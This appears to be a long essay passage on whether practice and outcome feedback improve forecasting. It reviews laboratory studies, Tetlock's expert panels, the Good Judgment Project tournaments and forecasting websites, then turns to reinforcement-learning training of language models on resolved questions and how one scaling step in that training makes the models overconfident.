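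According to the review by Niu and Harvey, many studies found that people learned nothing from outcome feedback when there were more than two or three cues, or when the relationship between cues and outcome was nonlinear. In several experiments with more complex tasks, outcome feedback made predictions worse.

Feedback can harm forecasts because people react to the noise in it. That is why feedback reduced bias but not error in Niu and Harvey's first inflation experiment. The scatter in people's forecasts was 0.81 percentage points while they were seeing results, compared with 0.69 in the group that saw none. In the second experiment, scatter was again higher among people who saw the true figure every time (0.76 compared with 0.71), but it did not increase significantly when the screen also stated how far too high or too low the forecast had been.

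Feedback on calibration helped the football forecasters studied by Benson and Önkal. Niu and Harvey report that forecasters in the same study who received only the results became less overconfident over the four weeks, but their Brier scores and calibration got worse. Seeing the results may not have caused the decline, since the later games may have been harder to predict.

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer drew the most pessimistic conclusion from this kind of research in his 1980 paper "In one word: Not from experience". He thought that people lack the mental schemas they need for tasks in which the same cues can be followed by different outcomes, and that learning is harder in ordinary life than in the laboratory. In Einhorn and Hogarth's summary, people outside the laboratory may not know that there is anything to learn, or what it is, and often can't tell whether they have learned it.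 Einhorn and Hogarth ask what, if anything, the United States learned from the Vietnam War.

Todd and Hammond's explanation, that people can't tell from a result what to change, is less pessimistic than a general inability to deal with probability, because better feedback could fix the problem. Niu and Harvey point to experiments that help decide between the two. Each cue was an adviser's suggested answer, so people could see directly from the true answer which advisers had been close and which had been far off. They learned faster from outcomes in this task than in the usual one, though both were uncertain. This favours Todd and Hammond's explanation, since a general inability to deal with probability should have held people back in both tasks.

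William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reviewed experiments in 1989 and concluded that people performed better when told how the cues relate to the outcome, for example that past grades count twice as much as attendance, and that describing people's own habits of judgment to them added little. The art lecture that improved discrimination in Stone and Opel's experiment worked in a similar way.

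People can evidently use regularities that they would not discover by themselves, which is a point in favour of instruction over practice. However, an experimenter can tell people the correct weights only because she chose them. Nobody knows the correct weights for predicting a coup, so an instructor in political forecasting can offer only rough guidance, such as starting from how often similar events have happened.

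### Hindsight bias and growing confidence

People learn little from even a clear outcome if they think they saw it coming. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning what happened, that one had expected it. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of possible results, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterward, they asked the students to recall those estimates as accurately as they could. For events that the students believed had happened, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had.

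A forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance, but remembers giving it 60% after it happens, has lost most of the reason to change her methods. She will also think the event was easier to foresee than it was, and may expect the next one to be equally obvious. A written record corrects the false memory, which is one reason forecasting tournaments store every probability, but it doesn't stop people from explaining the outcome as if it had been inevitable. Hindsight bias is therefore strong evidence that merely living through events teaches little, but much weaker evidence against practice with recorded, scored forecasts.

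Some direct evidence suggests that repetition without feedback makes people more confident. In Niu and Harvey's first experiment, people who never saw the true inflation figures became more confident, from an average of 56% in the first ten forecasts to 60% in the second ten, although the average size of their errors did not change. Their overconfidence rose from 29 to 38 percentage points. Higher confidence can explain less than half of that increase, and the rest must come from fewer forecasts being close enough to count as correct. People who had seen results in the first half did not become more confident. The effect is small, and Niu and Harvey reported no such rise in overconfidence in their larger second experiment.

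More information, like more experience, can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment, described in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people read a case study in stages and answered questions about the person in it. The more they read, the more their confidence exceeded their accuracy. An analyst who spends years reading about one country is in a similar position, although unlike Oskamp's readers she also sees some of her predictions fail.

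Seeing failures may not be enough to learn from them. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how well each one would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. Kahneman and Klein report that this did not weaken his sense that he understood each new candidate. The feedback was accurate, but it concerned the assessments as a group, while his feeling of insight came from the individual in front of him.

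### Tetlock's political experts

The most important evidence about world events comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts, including professors, journalists and government officials, who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their fields. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a later article by Tetlock and colleagues, counts about 29,000 predictions. Other accounts give 82,361 because they count the probability of each possible outcome separately, and most questions had three.

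For each question, the experts divided ten points among the possible outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. One example Collins gives in *Expert Political Judgment* is whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. This format made the forecasts easy to score, unlike the vague statements that experts usually make in public.

The experts Tetlock studied were only slightly more accurate than chance, and usually less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. They did especially badly on forecasts three to five years ahead. Specialists did no better in their own fields than experts from other fields, whom he called dilettantes. Neither years of experience nor access to classified information predicted accuracy, and the experts who appeared most often in the media were particularly inaccurate.

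Style of thinking did predict accuracy. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and are readier to change their minds. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who did worst on long-term questions within their own specialisms. We would expect the reverse if knowing a subject made people better at forecasting it. Knowing more may just help hedgehogs find reasons why their big idea still applies.

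Knowledge of the world seems to help forecasters until they are about as informed as a well-read outsider, and further specialisation adds little. Kahneman and Klein go too far when they say that Tetlock's experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers and conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Those readers were highly educated people who followed world affairs, and Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, emphasises that the experts, though bad, did better than others, including undergraduates.

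The success of the simple rules is also evidence against the claim that prediction is impossible, because extrapolating from the past can beat chance only if the past contains some information about the future. Kahneman and Klein themselves observe that algorithms can exploit regularities too weak for people to notice or apply consistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical rules were more accurate than human judges in 63 studies and less accurate in only 8. Tetlock's results fit that pattern. The experts had something to learn, even if it was only to stay closer to the base rate or the recent trend, and they had not learned it from long experience.

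The finding about years of experience is harder to interpret. Tetlock compared people with longer and shorter careers rather than following the same people over time, and almost all of them were already established when the study began. If forecasters learn most of what they can in their first year or two, as the sudden improvements in laboratory studies suggest they might, comparing experts with 8 and 20 years of experience would not detect that learning.

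### Experience without practice

Supporters of practice reply that Tetlock's experts had hardly practised. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), including Tetlock, point out that the experts had no incentives for accuracy, no training in the use of probabilities and little practice in giving them. Perhaps most importantly, they didn't get timely and unambiguous feedback. Before the study, most would rarely have attached a number to a prediction, so almost nothing from their 12 years of experience could have been scored. During the study, an expert who made a five-year forecast had to wait five years to learn from it.

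This reply is largely right. We shouldn't expect people to improve over 12 years if they can't see how well they did, so we can't conclude from Tetlock's results that clear scores would have been useless. Given those results, a long career is still a poor reason to trust a political expert's forecasts, since most careers in political commentary offer no better feedback than these experts had.

Sceptics can respond that clear feedback wouldn't have been enough either, because people can explain it away. When Tetlock asked experts about their failed predictions, many said they had almost been right, or that the event was still coming and only their timing was off. Some of these excuses may have been true, since one failed prediction doesn't prove bad judgment. A Brier score averaged over a hundred questions is much harder to excuse, but none of the experts received one in their ordinary work.

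The tournaments that began in 2011 gave forecasters much of what Tetlock's experts lacked. Their questions also covered much shorter periods, and the longest ran for about a year, roughly as long as the shortest in Tetlock's study. Better accuracy in the tournaments could therefore come from easier questions as well as from practice. Even if tournament forecasters do learn from their results, that would not show whether anyone can learn to forecast politics five years ahead.

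## What the geopolitical forecasting tournaments found

Both sides of the debate over whether practice helps cite the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers forecast elections, wars and sanctions well, and saw their scores updated every time a question closed, which supporters take as evidence that practice works. Sceptics point out that volunteers with a year's experience were no more accurate than newcomers.

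In Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, the project's researchers argue, like Kahneman and Klein, that skill requires a stable environment and opportunities to practise. They add that it helps if people care enough to practise deliberately. The project gave its forecasters constant feedback, and some of them stayed exceptionally accurate for years. It is hard to tell whether they learned from their results or were already good when they arrived, because the project randomly assigned instruction but gave everyone feedback.

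### How the tournaments worked

The project competed in four yearly tournaments between September 2011 and May 2015, each lasting about nine months. Every year its forecasters could choose among 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. New questions appeared roughly every week and stayed open for 114 days on average. Forecasters could change their answers as often as they liked. Their score on each question was their average error over all the days they had a forecast in place, so a bad forecast continued to count against them each day until they replaced it.

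New recruits first took a set of tests. The researchers then randomly assigned them to either a training module of less than an hour or a control group. People who came back the next year stayed in the same condition, with a few exceptions, mainly the superforecasters (the top 2% of each condition), whom the researchers moved into elite teams. Forecasters earned up to $250 a year for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, but they could all see their own scores and rank.

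Everyone got this feedback, so the evidence about practice comes from comparing people who chose to return with people who had just joined, and from tracking scores over time.

### An hour of instruction and a year of experience

The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different estimates, to use statistical models and to watch for common biases. In the first year, it reduced the average Brier score from 0.42 to 0.38 on the 0 to 2 scale. Chang and colleagues report improvements of 10 to 12% in the first two years and 6 to 7% in the last two.

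Later versions of the module also advised forecasters to hold post-mortems, the part of the training closest to learning from resolved questions. Forecasters seem to have made little use of this advice. In the fourth year, trained forecasters wrote 6,714 explanations of their forecasts and cited post-mortems in only 88. The forecasts accompanying those 88 were unusually bad, probably because people tend to hold a post-mortem after getting something wrong, as Chang and colleagues suggest.

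Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones at the beginning of each year and were still more accurate at the end. This suggests that untrained forecasters weren't learning the training module's lessons from resolved questions, since we would expect that to close the gap. Both groups may still have been learning other things at the same rate.

The size of the training effect is somewhat disputed. In statistical models that estimate each forecaster's underlying ability and control for other variables, the benefits of training and teamwork in the first two years often shrink, and sometimes disappear or reverse. This is a reason for caution about how training works, but random assignment still supports the simple comparison between trained and untrained people. Controlling for something that training itself changed, such as how people use the probability scale, could also remove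 part of a real effect.

The project came closest to testing practice when it compared veterans with newcomers. Veterans had already spent a tournament year making forecasts and seeing how they turned out, and both groups chose from the same new questions. Chang and colleagues report these average Brier scores, with the number of people in brackets.

| Group | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
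| Untrained newcomers | 0.39 (46) | 0.33 (60) |
| Untrained veterans | 0.39 (148) | 0.36 (56) |
| Trained newcomers | 0.35 (52) | 0.32 (44) |
| Trained veterans | 0.34 (153) | 0.33 (53) |

Experience made no significant difference in any year. In the third year, untrained veterans scored worse than untrained newcomers, though this could be chance. Chang and colleagues report no separate scores for fourth-year veterans. Their totals imply only 12 untrained and 14 trained veterans that year, far too few to be informative.

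In both years shown in the table, newcomers who had taken the module did better than untrained people with at least a year of experience, by 0.04 each time. An hour of instruction seems to have helped more than a year of making forecasts and seeing the results. This is the project's best evidence against the idea that people learn the principles of forecasting through practice alone.

Selection complicates the comparison, because the veterans had lost their top 2%, who became superforecasters. This made the remaining veterans look worse, but probably not by much. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, removing the best 2% worsens the average of the rest by about 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.014 on the standardised scale that Chang and colleagues use to adjust for question difficulty. The gap between untrained veterans and untrained newcomers in the third year was 0.10, so even two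 rounds of promotion would explain less than a third of it.

A bigger problem is that some of the third-year newcomers may not have been new to forecasting. After the second year, IARPA stopped funding the four rival university teams, and the Good Judgment Project took in forecasters from them. These forecasters had been answering the same kind of question for up to two years, so some could have had as much practice as the veterans, or more.

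Selection could also have favoured the veterans. They had met the previous year's participation target and wanted to take part again, so they were probably keener than the average newcomer. If keener people forecast better, the veterans should have had an advantage even if they had learned nothing.

The second year is therefore the cleaner comparison, but not a very precise one. With trained and untrained people combined, veterans scored about 0.01 better than newcomers on the standardised scale. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published group sizes and spreads, runs from about 0.07 better to 0.05 worse. Training improved scores by 0.15 that year, so a year of practice probably helped much less than training, but it could have helped about half as much.

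### What "targeted practice" measures

Despite these results, Chang and colleagues conclude that practice improves accuracy. They base this on what they call targeted practice, the average number of forecasts a person makes per question.

The number of forecasts a person makes is an imperfect measure of practice on resolved questions, because it includes repeated forecasts on the same question. If two people each answer 60 questions and see all 60 results, but one makes a single forecast per question and the other makes three, the second is counted as having practised three times as much, although both have learned the same number of outcomes. The second person has put in more effort and kept up with the news. Both tend to improve scores, particularly when the score counts every day that a forecast stands, but neither requires learning from resolved questions.

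Chang and colleagues controlled for training, cognitive ability and motivation, and found that people who made more forecasts per question scored better in all four years. The relationship was much weaker in the last two years, when the coefficient fell from about −0.08 to −0.01. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't directly test deliberate practice in Ericsson's sense because they didn't measure how hard people concentrated.

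They also argue that targeted practice helps explain why training works. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through a particular behaviour. Their hypothesis was that training leads people to update their forecasts more often, which makes them more accurate. They say in their discussion section that the data supported this model in three of the four years, but in their results section they report a significant indirect effect in only two, the first and the third, and the third was borderline. In both years the indirect effect was 0.02, a small part of the total benefit of training.

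Even a strong mediation result would be little evidence on whether practice improves forecasting, because the mediation analysis doesn't use the outcomes of earlier questions. Such a result would show that instruction leads people to revisit their open questions.

A later analysis of the same tournaments can separate updating from learning. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 people who worked independently and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured how the person updated in one half, and used this to predict their accuracy in the other. This prevents a lucky run on a few questions from creating a link between updating and accuracy.

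The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts. People who updated more often and in smaller steps than the median had an average Brier score of 0.292, while people who made large, infrequent updates scored 0.432. Most of this difference came from discrimination, which was 0.293 in the first group and 0.174 in the second. Calibration error was small in both groups, at 0.002 and 0.023.

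But frequent updaters' first forecasts on a question were no better than other people's. Their advantage appeared as they revised their forecasts, and it was large by the last one. Atanasov and colleagues write that frequent updaters "improved over time", meaning that their forecasts improved while a question was still open.

If people who updated often had learned something general from earlier questions, their first forecasts on new questions should have been better, but they were not. This is a serious problem for using forecasts per question as a measure of practice. Frequent updaters seem to have been better informed by the end of a question. They logged in more often, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics to begin with.

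The number of questions people attempted is a better measure of practice, because it is closer to the number of outcomes they saw. It did not correlate with average accuracy. This is weak evidence that practice doesn't help, since people who attempted more questions had less time for each, which could have cancelled out a benefit from seeing more outcomes. We also can't tell from this number how many of the questions had resolved before people made their later forecasts.

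People who made small updates had better first forecasts, which is presumably why they needed to change them less. They also scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, or reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Their small updates were probably a sign of skill more than a cause of it. When Atanasov and colleagues shrank everyone's updates by up to 30% in a simulation, the accuracy of the final forecasts got worse by as much as 4%. Making updates 20 to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%. A forecaster who deliberately made smaller updates would therefore probably do worse.

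Training again has better support than practice. Trained people made updates that were 12% smaller on average, which accounted for an estimated 29% of the benefit of training. Because the researchers assigned training at random, selection can't explain why trained people updated differently, though it could still affect the 29% estimate. Updating more often accounted for an estimated 17% of the benefit, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

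### Improvement during the year

Chang and colleagues' second argument for practice is that scores improved during each tournament year. They calculated a daily Brier score for each forecaster by scoring all of that person's open questions against the eventual outcomes. The average fell over the year among both trained and untrained forecasters.

But forecasts also get easier as a question approaches its deadline. On the first day of a tournament every question is new, while by the last weeks many of the open questions are close to being settled, so the average score would fall even if nobody learned from the questions that had already closed. The graphs in Chang and colleagues' paper plot scores by calendar date rather than by the time left before each deadline, so they can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of questions getting easier.

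Moore and colleagues studied whether people became better at judging how much they knew, using 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people in the first three years of the project. They compared the probabilities people gave to the outcomes they considered most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

In the first month of the project, forecasters were 59% confident and right 57% of the time. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% confident and right 76.1% of the time. The questions changed over that period, and some were much easier than others, so the large gain in accuracy and the small gain in calibration may not reflect better forecasting. Within each question, Moore and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together as the closing date approached, and that confidence stayed slightly too high throughout.

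Forecasters in their second or third year were no better calibrated than those in their first. The paper contradicts itself on whether calibration improved within a single year. Its results section reports that calibration improved between the beginning and end of a tournament year, but its discussion of limitations reports no evidence of improvement during the year or across the three years. The safest reading is that any improvement was small.

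Calibration didn't have much room to improve. Among people working alone, those without training were overconfident by only 4.3 percentage points, and those assigned to training by 2.0. Moore and colleagues say that the forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and compare them to weather forecasters, who usually have years of daily feedback. If volunteers can be that well calibrated in their first year, good calibration among experienced meteorologists is weaker evidence that practice improves calibration than it first appears.

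However, when forecasters said they were certain of an outcome, they were right only 84% of the time, and these forecasts made up nearly 8% of the total. Anyone who reviewed their own record could have noticed this and stopped giving 100%. Some may have done so and been replaced by newcomers who made the same mistake. Moore and colleagues don't report this error by level of experience, so we can't tell whether this happened.

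Selection could also have affected these comparisons. Moore and colleagues left out the superforecasters, so the group with two or three years of experience lacked its best performers. If practice makes a small minority excellent and doesn't help anyone else, their improvement would not show up in this analysis.

Training reduced overconfidence about as much at the end of the year as at the beginning, which surprised Moore and colleagues. They suggest that regular scores may have helped people keep using what they had been taught. If so, practice would help maintain a skill even if it rarely creates one. The project's data can't be used to check this, because every group that took the training also saw scores afterward.

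### Whether superforecasters kept improving

The ordinary veterans had lost their best members, who were selected as superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years after their selection, across hundreds of questions.

Because luck helps people get picked as superforecasters, we would expect the group to fall back towards the average on new questions. In Atanasov and colleagues' data, the correlation between people's scores on two random halves of their questions was 0.75. With that correlation, someone two standard deviations better than average on one half should be about 1.5 better on the other. Superforecasters didn't fall back as expected, so something probably made them better after they were chosen.

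Practice could be the reason, but a lot else changed at the same time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the researchers put superforecasters in teams with only each other, where they were more likely than other participants to share news and ask each other questions. Their new title also gave them a reputation to live up to. After their promotion, superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 among the independent forecasters Atanasov and colleagues studied.

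Mellers, Stone and colleagues attribute the superforecasters' success to their cognitive abilities and styles, task skills, motivation, and enriched environment. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". That seems right, but teams and extra effort, rather than practice, could account for the created part. To measure the effect of practice, the project would have had to leave a random half of the top 2% working alone and see whether they kept their lead as well as those put in teams.

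*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that the best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that requires deliberate practice, sustained effort and constant monitoring of current affairs. Their view is weak evidence that practice helps, because people who are good at something and work hard at it will naturally credit the work. Of these, monitoring current affairs has the most direct support, given how much frequent updaters improved while questions were open.

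### Experience in a later tournament and on public websites

In 2017, IARPA launched another tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to find ways to combine human forecasts with those of statistical models. It randomly assigned volunteers to research groups, but not to different amounts of practice. In the first season, 326 of one group's volunteers made at least five forecasts each, choosing from 188 questions.

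Forecasters' past accuracy strongly predicted their later accuracy. After 80 questions had resolved, a statistical model using people's earlier results, activity, test scores and background explained 57% of the variation in their accuracy on later questions. By the time 20 questions had resolved, earlier results were more useful predictors than the tests. In the second season, with 547 paid workers and 398 questions, the same approach explained 35% of the variation after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

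As more questions resolved, researchers learned more about who was good at forecasting, but the stable ranking isn't evidence that the forecasters improved. The ranking would have been equally stable if everyone had learned at the same rate or if nobody had learned anything. The results do make it less likely that practice turns many poor forecasters into excellent ones within a season, since early scores would then predict later ones poorly.

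In the first season, until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their later accuracy better than their scores did. This is weak evidence that practice helps, because volunteers chose how much to do, and the keenest were probably better from the start. Activity predicted accuracy much less well in the second season, when the paid workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and so differed less in how much they did. Atanasov and Himmelstein, who review many such predictors of skill, warn that the relationships are correlational and consider them more useful for finding good forecasters than for learning to forecast well.

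Public forecasting websites have much longer records. On PredictionBook, where hobbyists have posted predictions since 2008 and can judge the outcomes themselves, accuracy rises with the number of predictions a person has made, in a pattern that looks almost exactly like a learning curve. The 615 people who made a single prediction had an average Brier score of 0.245 (on the 0 to 1 scale), barely better than saying 50%. The average was 0.212 for people with 5 to 10 predictions, 0.167 for those with 26 to 100, and 0.153 for the 76 people with more than 100. Overconfidence fell just as steadily. People with one prediction would have scored best by moving their forecasts almost halfway towards 50%, while the most active users needed to move theirs only about 6% of the way.

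However, these are different people. Someone whose first prediction goes badly may never make a second, and someone who enjoys thinking about probability is likely to stay for years. Testing whether practice matters requires following the same people over time. Among users with more than 100 predictions, the average score was 0.153 for the first 50 predictions and 0.156 for the last 50. Most or all of the apparent learning curve therefore seems to come from differences in who keeps predicting.

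The regulars' later questions may have been harder, which would hide some improvement. Other users' forecasts on the same questions averaged 0.147 for the early set and 0.156 for the late one. Relative to other users, the regulars therefore improved by about 0.006, far smaller than the 0.092 gap between people with one prediction and people with more than 100.

Among users with at least 50 predictions, the score improved from 0.159 on the first ten to 0.153 on the next 40. Other users' scores on the same questions improved by 0.003, and the remaining gain of 0.003 could easily be noise. This is little evidence of the early learning seen in laboratory training, where nearly all of the gain followed the first feedback.

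PredictionBook is also an imperfect test. Many regulars had probably practised elsewhere before they joined. Some of their early predictions would also still have been open when they made their last ones, so they had seen fewer outcomes than their number of predictions suggests. The public scores on Metaculus, a more formal website, don't show whether individuals improve, because they are for the combined forecast of all users. That forecast can improve because better people join, even if no individual learns anything. Metaculus has offered individual records to researchers who ask for them. Those records would allow a better test, with experience measured by how many of a person's questions had resolved before each forecast.

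### Testing practice directly

None of these tournaments or websites randomly assigned people to practise, and there still seems to be no randomised test of practice on real geopolitical questions. Without random assignment, the existing comparisons are biased in different directions, because superforecasters had left the groups of ordinary veterans, while the regulars on PredictionBook are the people who chose to stay.

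Researchers cannot measure how much forecasters gain from learning outcomes by hiding the outcomes from half of them, because people who read the news in order to forecast will find out who won an election. Researchers could withhold only the scores and calibration graphs, as in the trial suggested earlier for weather offices, but this would test only the value of a summary.

A waiting list would work better. Researchers could recruit a large group and randomly choose half of them to spend six months forecasting questions that resolve within a few weeks. The other half would spend the same time reading and summarising news on the same subjects, without making forecasts. Then both halves would answer the same new questions, starting on the same day. Neither half would get instruction in forecasting. The final comparison would include everyone, even those who practised very little, so that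 it wasn't limited to the keenest participants. The paid season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition showed that a regular workload is feasible.

If practice improved scores by 0.05 on the standardised scale, a third of what training achieved in the Good Judgment Project's second year, the experiment would need about 400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This estimate uses the standard deviation of scores in the project, which was about 0.25. The project's own comparison that year had 98 newcomers.

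## The view that models can be trained on resolved questions in bulk

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 52,183 questions. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project could choose among 100 to 150 questions a year, so one who answered 150 a year would need about 350 years to answer as many. The model went through its questions five times, making eight forecasts per question each time, or about two million in all. Training took around 1,000 processor-hours, or about five days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

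People who expect models to learn forecasting from practice rely on this difference in volume. They can accept the sceptics' point that a single noisy outcome teaches very little, because chance averages out over tens of thousands of outcomes. Models also don't have to wait for outcomes, because they can practise on past events that happened after their knowledge cutoffs, as in a backtest. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents this as a way to train models on real events without paying people to label the data. A model can also attempt the same question many times without knowing the outcome, whereas a person who knows who won an election can't forecast it afresh.

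It is less clear what the practice teaches, since a model can raise its score by forecasting better, by absorbing news from the outcomes, or by learning to give readable answers. Newer models have little to gain from making their answers more readable. In Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for this kind of training, 99.8% of the model's answers were readable before training began.

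### How the training works

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for mathematics problems. The model receives a question, usually with some news from before the forecast date, and answers it several times. The answers differ in their reasoning and final probability because a language model picks its words partly at random. A program scores each answer against what happened, usually by the negative of its squared error so that higher is better, and then subtracts the group's average score. After each batch of questions, training makes the answers that scored above average slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely.

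This is outcome feedback, the kind people seem to learn least from. Comparing answers within a group makes the feedback more useful, because every answer is scored on the same question and the same outcome. But the method gives every word in an answer the same credit, so a bad argument that happens to end in a good forecast also becomes more likely.

Suppose the true, unknown chance of an event is 0.7, and four attempts give 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.04 and −0.01. Subtracting their average, −0.115, gives the 0.9 forecast a push of +0.105 and the 0.5 forecast a push of −0.135. If the event doesn't happen, the 0.9 forecast gets −0.295 and the 0.5 forecast gets +0.265. Weighting the two cases by 0.7 and 0.3 gives the average push over many questions like this one. The last column shows what happens if the program also divides by the standard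 deviation of the group's rewards, as standard GRPO does.

| Forecast | Push if yes | Push if no | Average push | Average push after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.135 | +0.265 | −0.015 | −0.63 |
| 0.6 | −0.045 | +0.155 | +0.015 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 | +0.075 | −0.125 | +0.015 | +0.38 |
| 0.9 | +0.105 | −0.295 | −0.015 | +0.37 |

Without the division, the average push depends only on how far a forecast is from 0.7. The two closer forecasts become more likely and the two farther ones less likely. Over many questions, the model's forecasts should therefore move towards the true chance, even though the program receives only a yes or a no for each question.

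A single question can easily push the model the wrong way. The 0.9 forecast is too high, but it gets the best score in the group 70% of the time. For the 0.5 forecast, the push varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.18, about 12 times the average push. Averaging over about 150 similar questions would reduce this noise to the size of the average push. A model can get through 150 questions in minutes, but a person might need a year or more, which is a good reason to expect models to learn more than people from scores alone.

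### How a scaling step causes overconfidence

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the adjustments about the same size from one question to the next. This seems a reasonable way to keep training stable in mathematics, where the right answer doesn't depend on chance, but in forecasting it changes what the model learns.

In the example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.096 if the event happens and 0.222 if it doesn't, because the squared error punishes bold forecasts heavily when they are wrong. Dividing by the larger number shrinks that punishment more than it shrinks the reward for being right. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, work out where this pushes the model when the groups are large. For a yes-or-no question with true chance q, where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the rewards after a yes and σ₀ the standard deviation after a no, the new target is

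target = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

With the numbers above, this is 7.29 / (7.29 + 1.35), or about 0.84 instead of 0.7.

The target then keeps moving. Once the model's forecasts cluster around 0.84, the two standard deviations differ even more, and the formula gives about 0.92. When the forecasts reach 0.92, it gives about 0.97. Unless the true chance is exactly 50%, the forecasts keep drifting until the model is certain.

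*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden chance of a yes. With the division, the simulated forecaster ended up giving the highest available probability to every category above 50% and the lowest to every category below it. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Both versions favored the correct answer on 75% of the questions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

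Bereket and Leskovec then trained a real language model to predict whether altering a particular gene would strongly affect cells. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Two other common training methods, which don't use the division, also produced well-calibrated forecasts, so learning from chance outcomes doesn't always make models overconfident.

The same problem appears with real news. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a model trained with standard GRPO gave probabilities below 10% or above 90% on 39.3% of questions, and many of these were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, it gave a 0% chance that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with President Macron. Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers then switched between English and Chinese or turned into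 gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for unreadable text.

Ye and colleagues trained a much larger model with and without the division. Its average Brier score, on the 0 to 2 scale, was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Part of the difference came from 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, each of which received the worst possible score. Without those answers, the average for the version with the division would be about 0.71. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division achieved little or nothing.

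### The first experiments

Early work trained models to forecast by imitation. According to Chandak and colleagues, Danny Halawi and three colleagues proposed in 2024 to train a model on its own written reasoning about past questions, keeping only the reasoning that led to a better Brier score than the prediction market's. The model learns only from its successes, because the reasoning behind its failures is discarded.

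In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained models on their worse forecasts as well as their better ones. They had two models with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, make pairs of forecasts on about 9,400 Polymarket questions that resolved between July and mid-December 2024. They then trained the models to be more likely to produce the reasoning that led to the more accurate forecast in each pair, and less likely to produce the other reasoning. They tested the models on 2,300 questions that resolved between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025.

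The researchers also trained copies of both models on random rankings instead of the real ones. The training data for these copies included the same news summaries and reasoning, but no true information about which forecasts were better. Human tournaments never had a control group like this. The average Brier scores, on the 0 to 1 scale, were as follows:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on random rankings | Trained on real outcomes |
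|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

Real outcomes account for about two-thirds of Phi-4's improvement and all of DeepSeek's. Turtel and colleagues suggest that the rest of Phi-4's improvement came from the news articles, since its knowledge cutoff was much earlier. Both trained models came close to the 0.196 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model.

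This is good evidence that the models learned something from the outcomes. But the comparison can't rule out that they learned facts about the news rather than how to forecast better, because only the models trained on real outcomes could learn who won that autumn's elections.

Rewarding whichever forecast came closer also encourages more extreme forecasts, for much the same reason as dividing by the standard deviation does. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 beats a forecast of 0.7 seven times out of ten, and this method doesn't account for how much worse the 0.9 forecast does the other three times. The results fit this explanation. After training, the share of questions on which the DeepSeek model's squared error was below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, but the share with squared error above 0.5 also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5%.

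In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, the same group then trained the DeepSeek model on the squared errors themselves. They used 10,000 Polymarket questions and another 100,000 that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorise the outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190. OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

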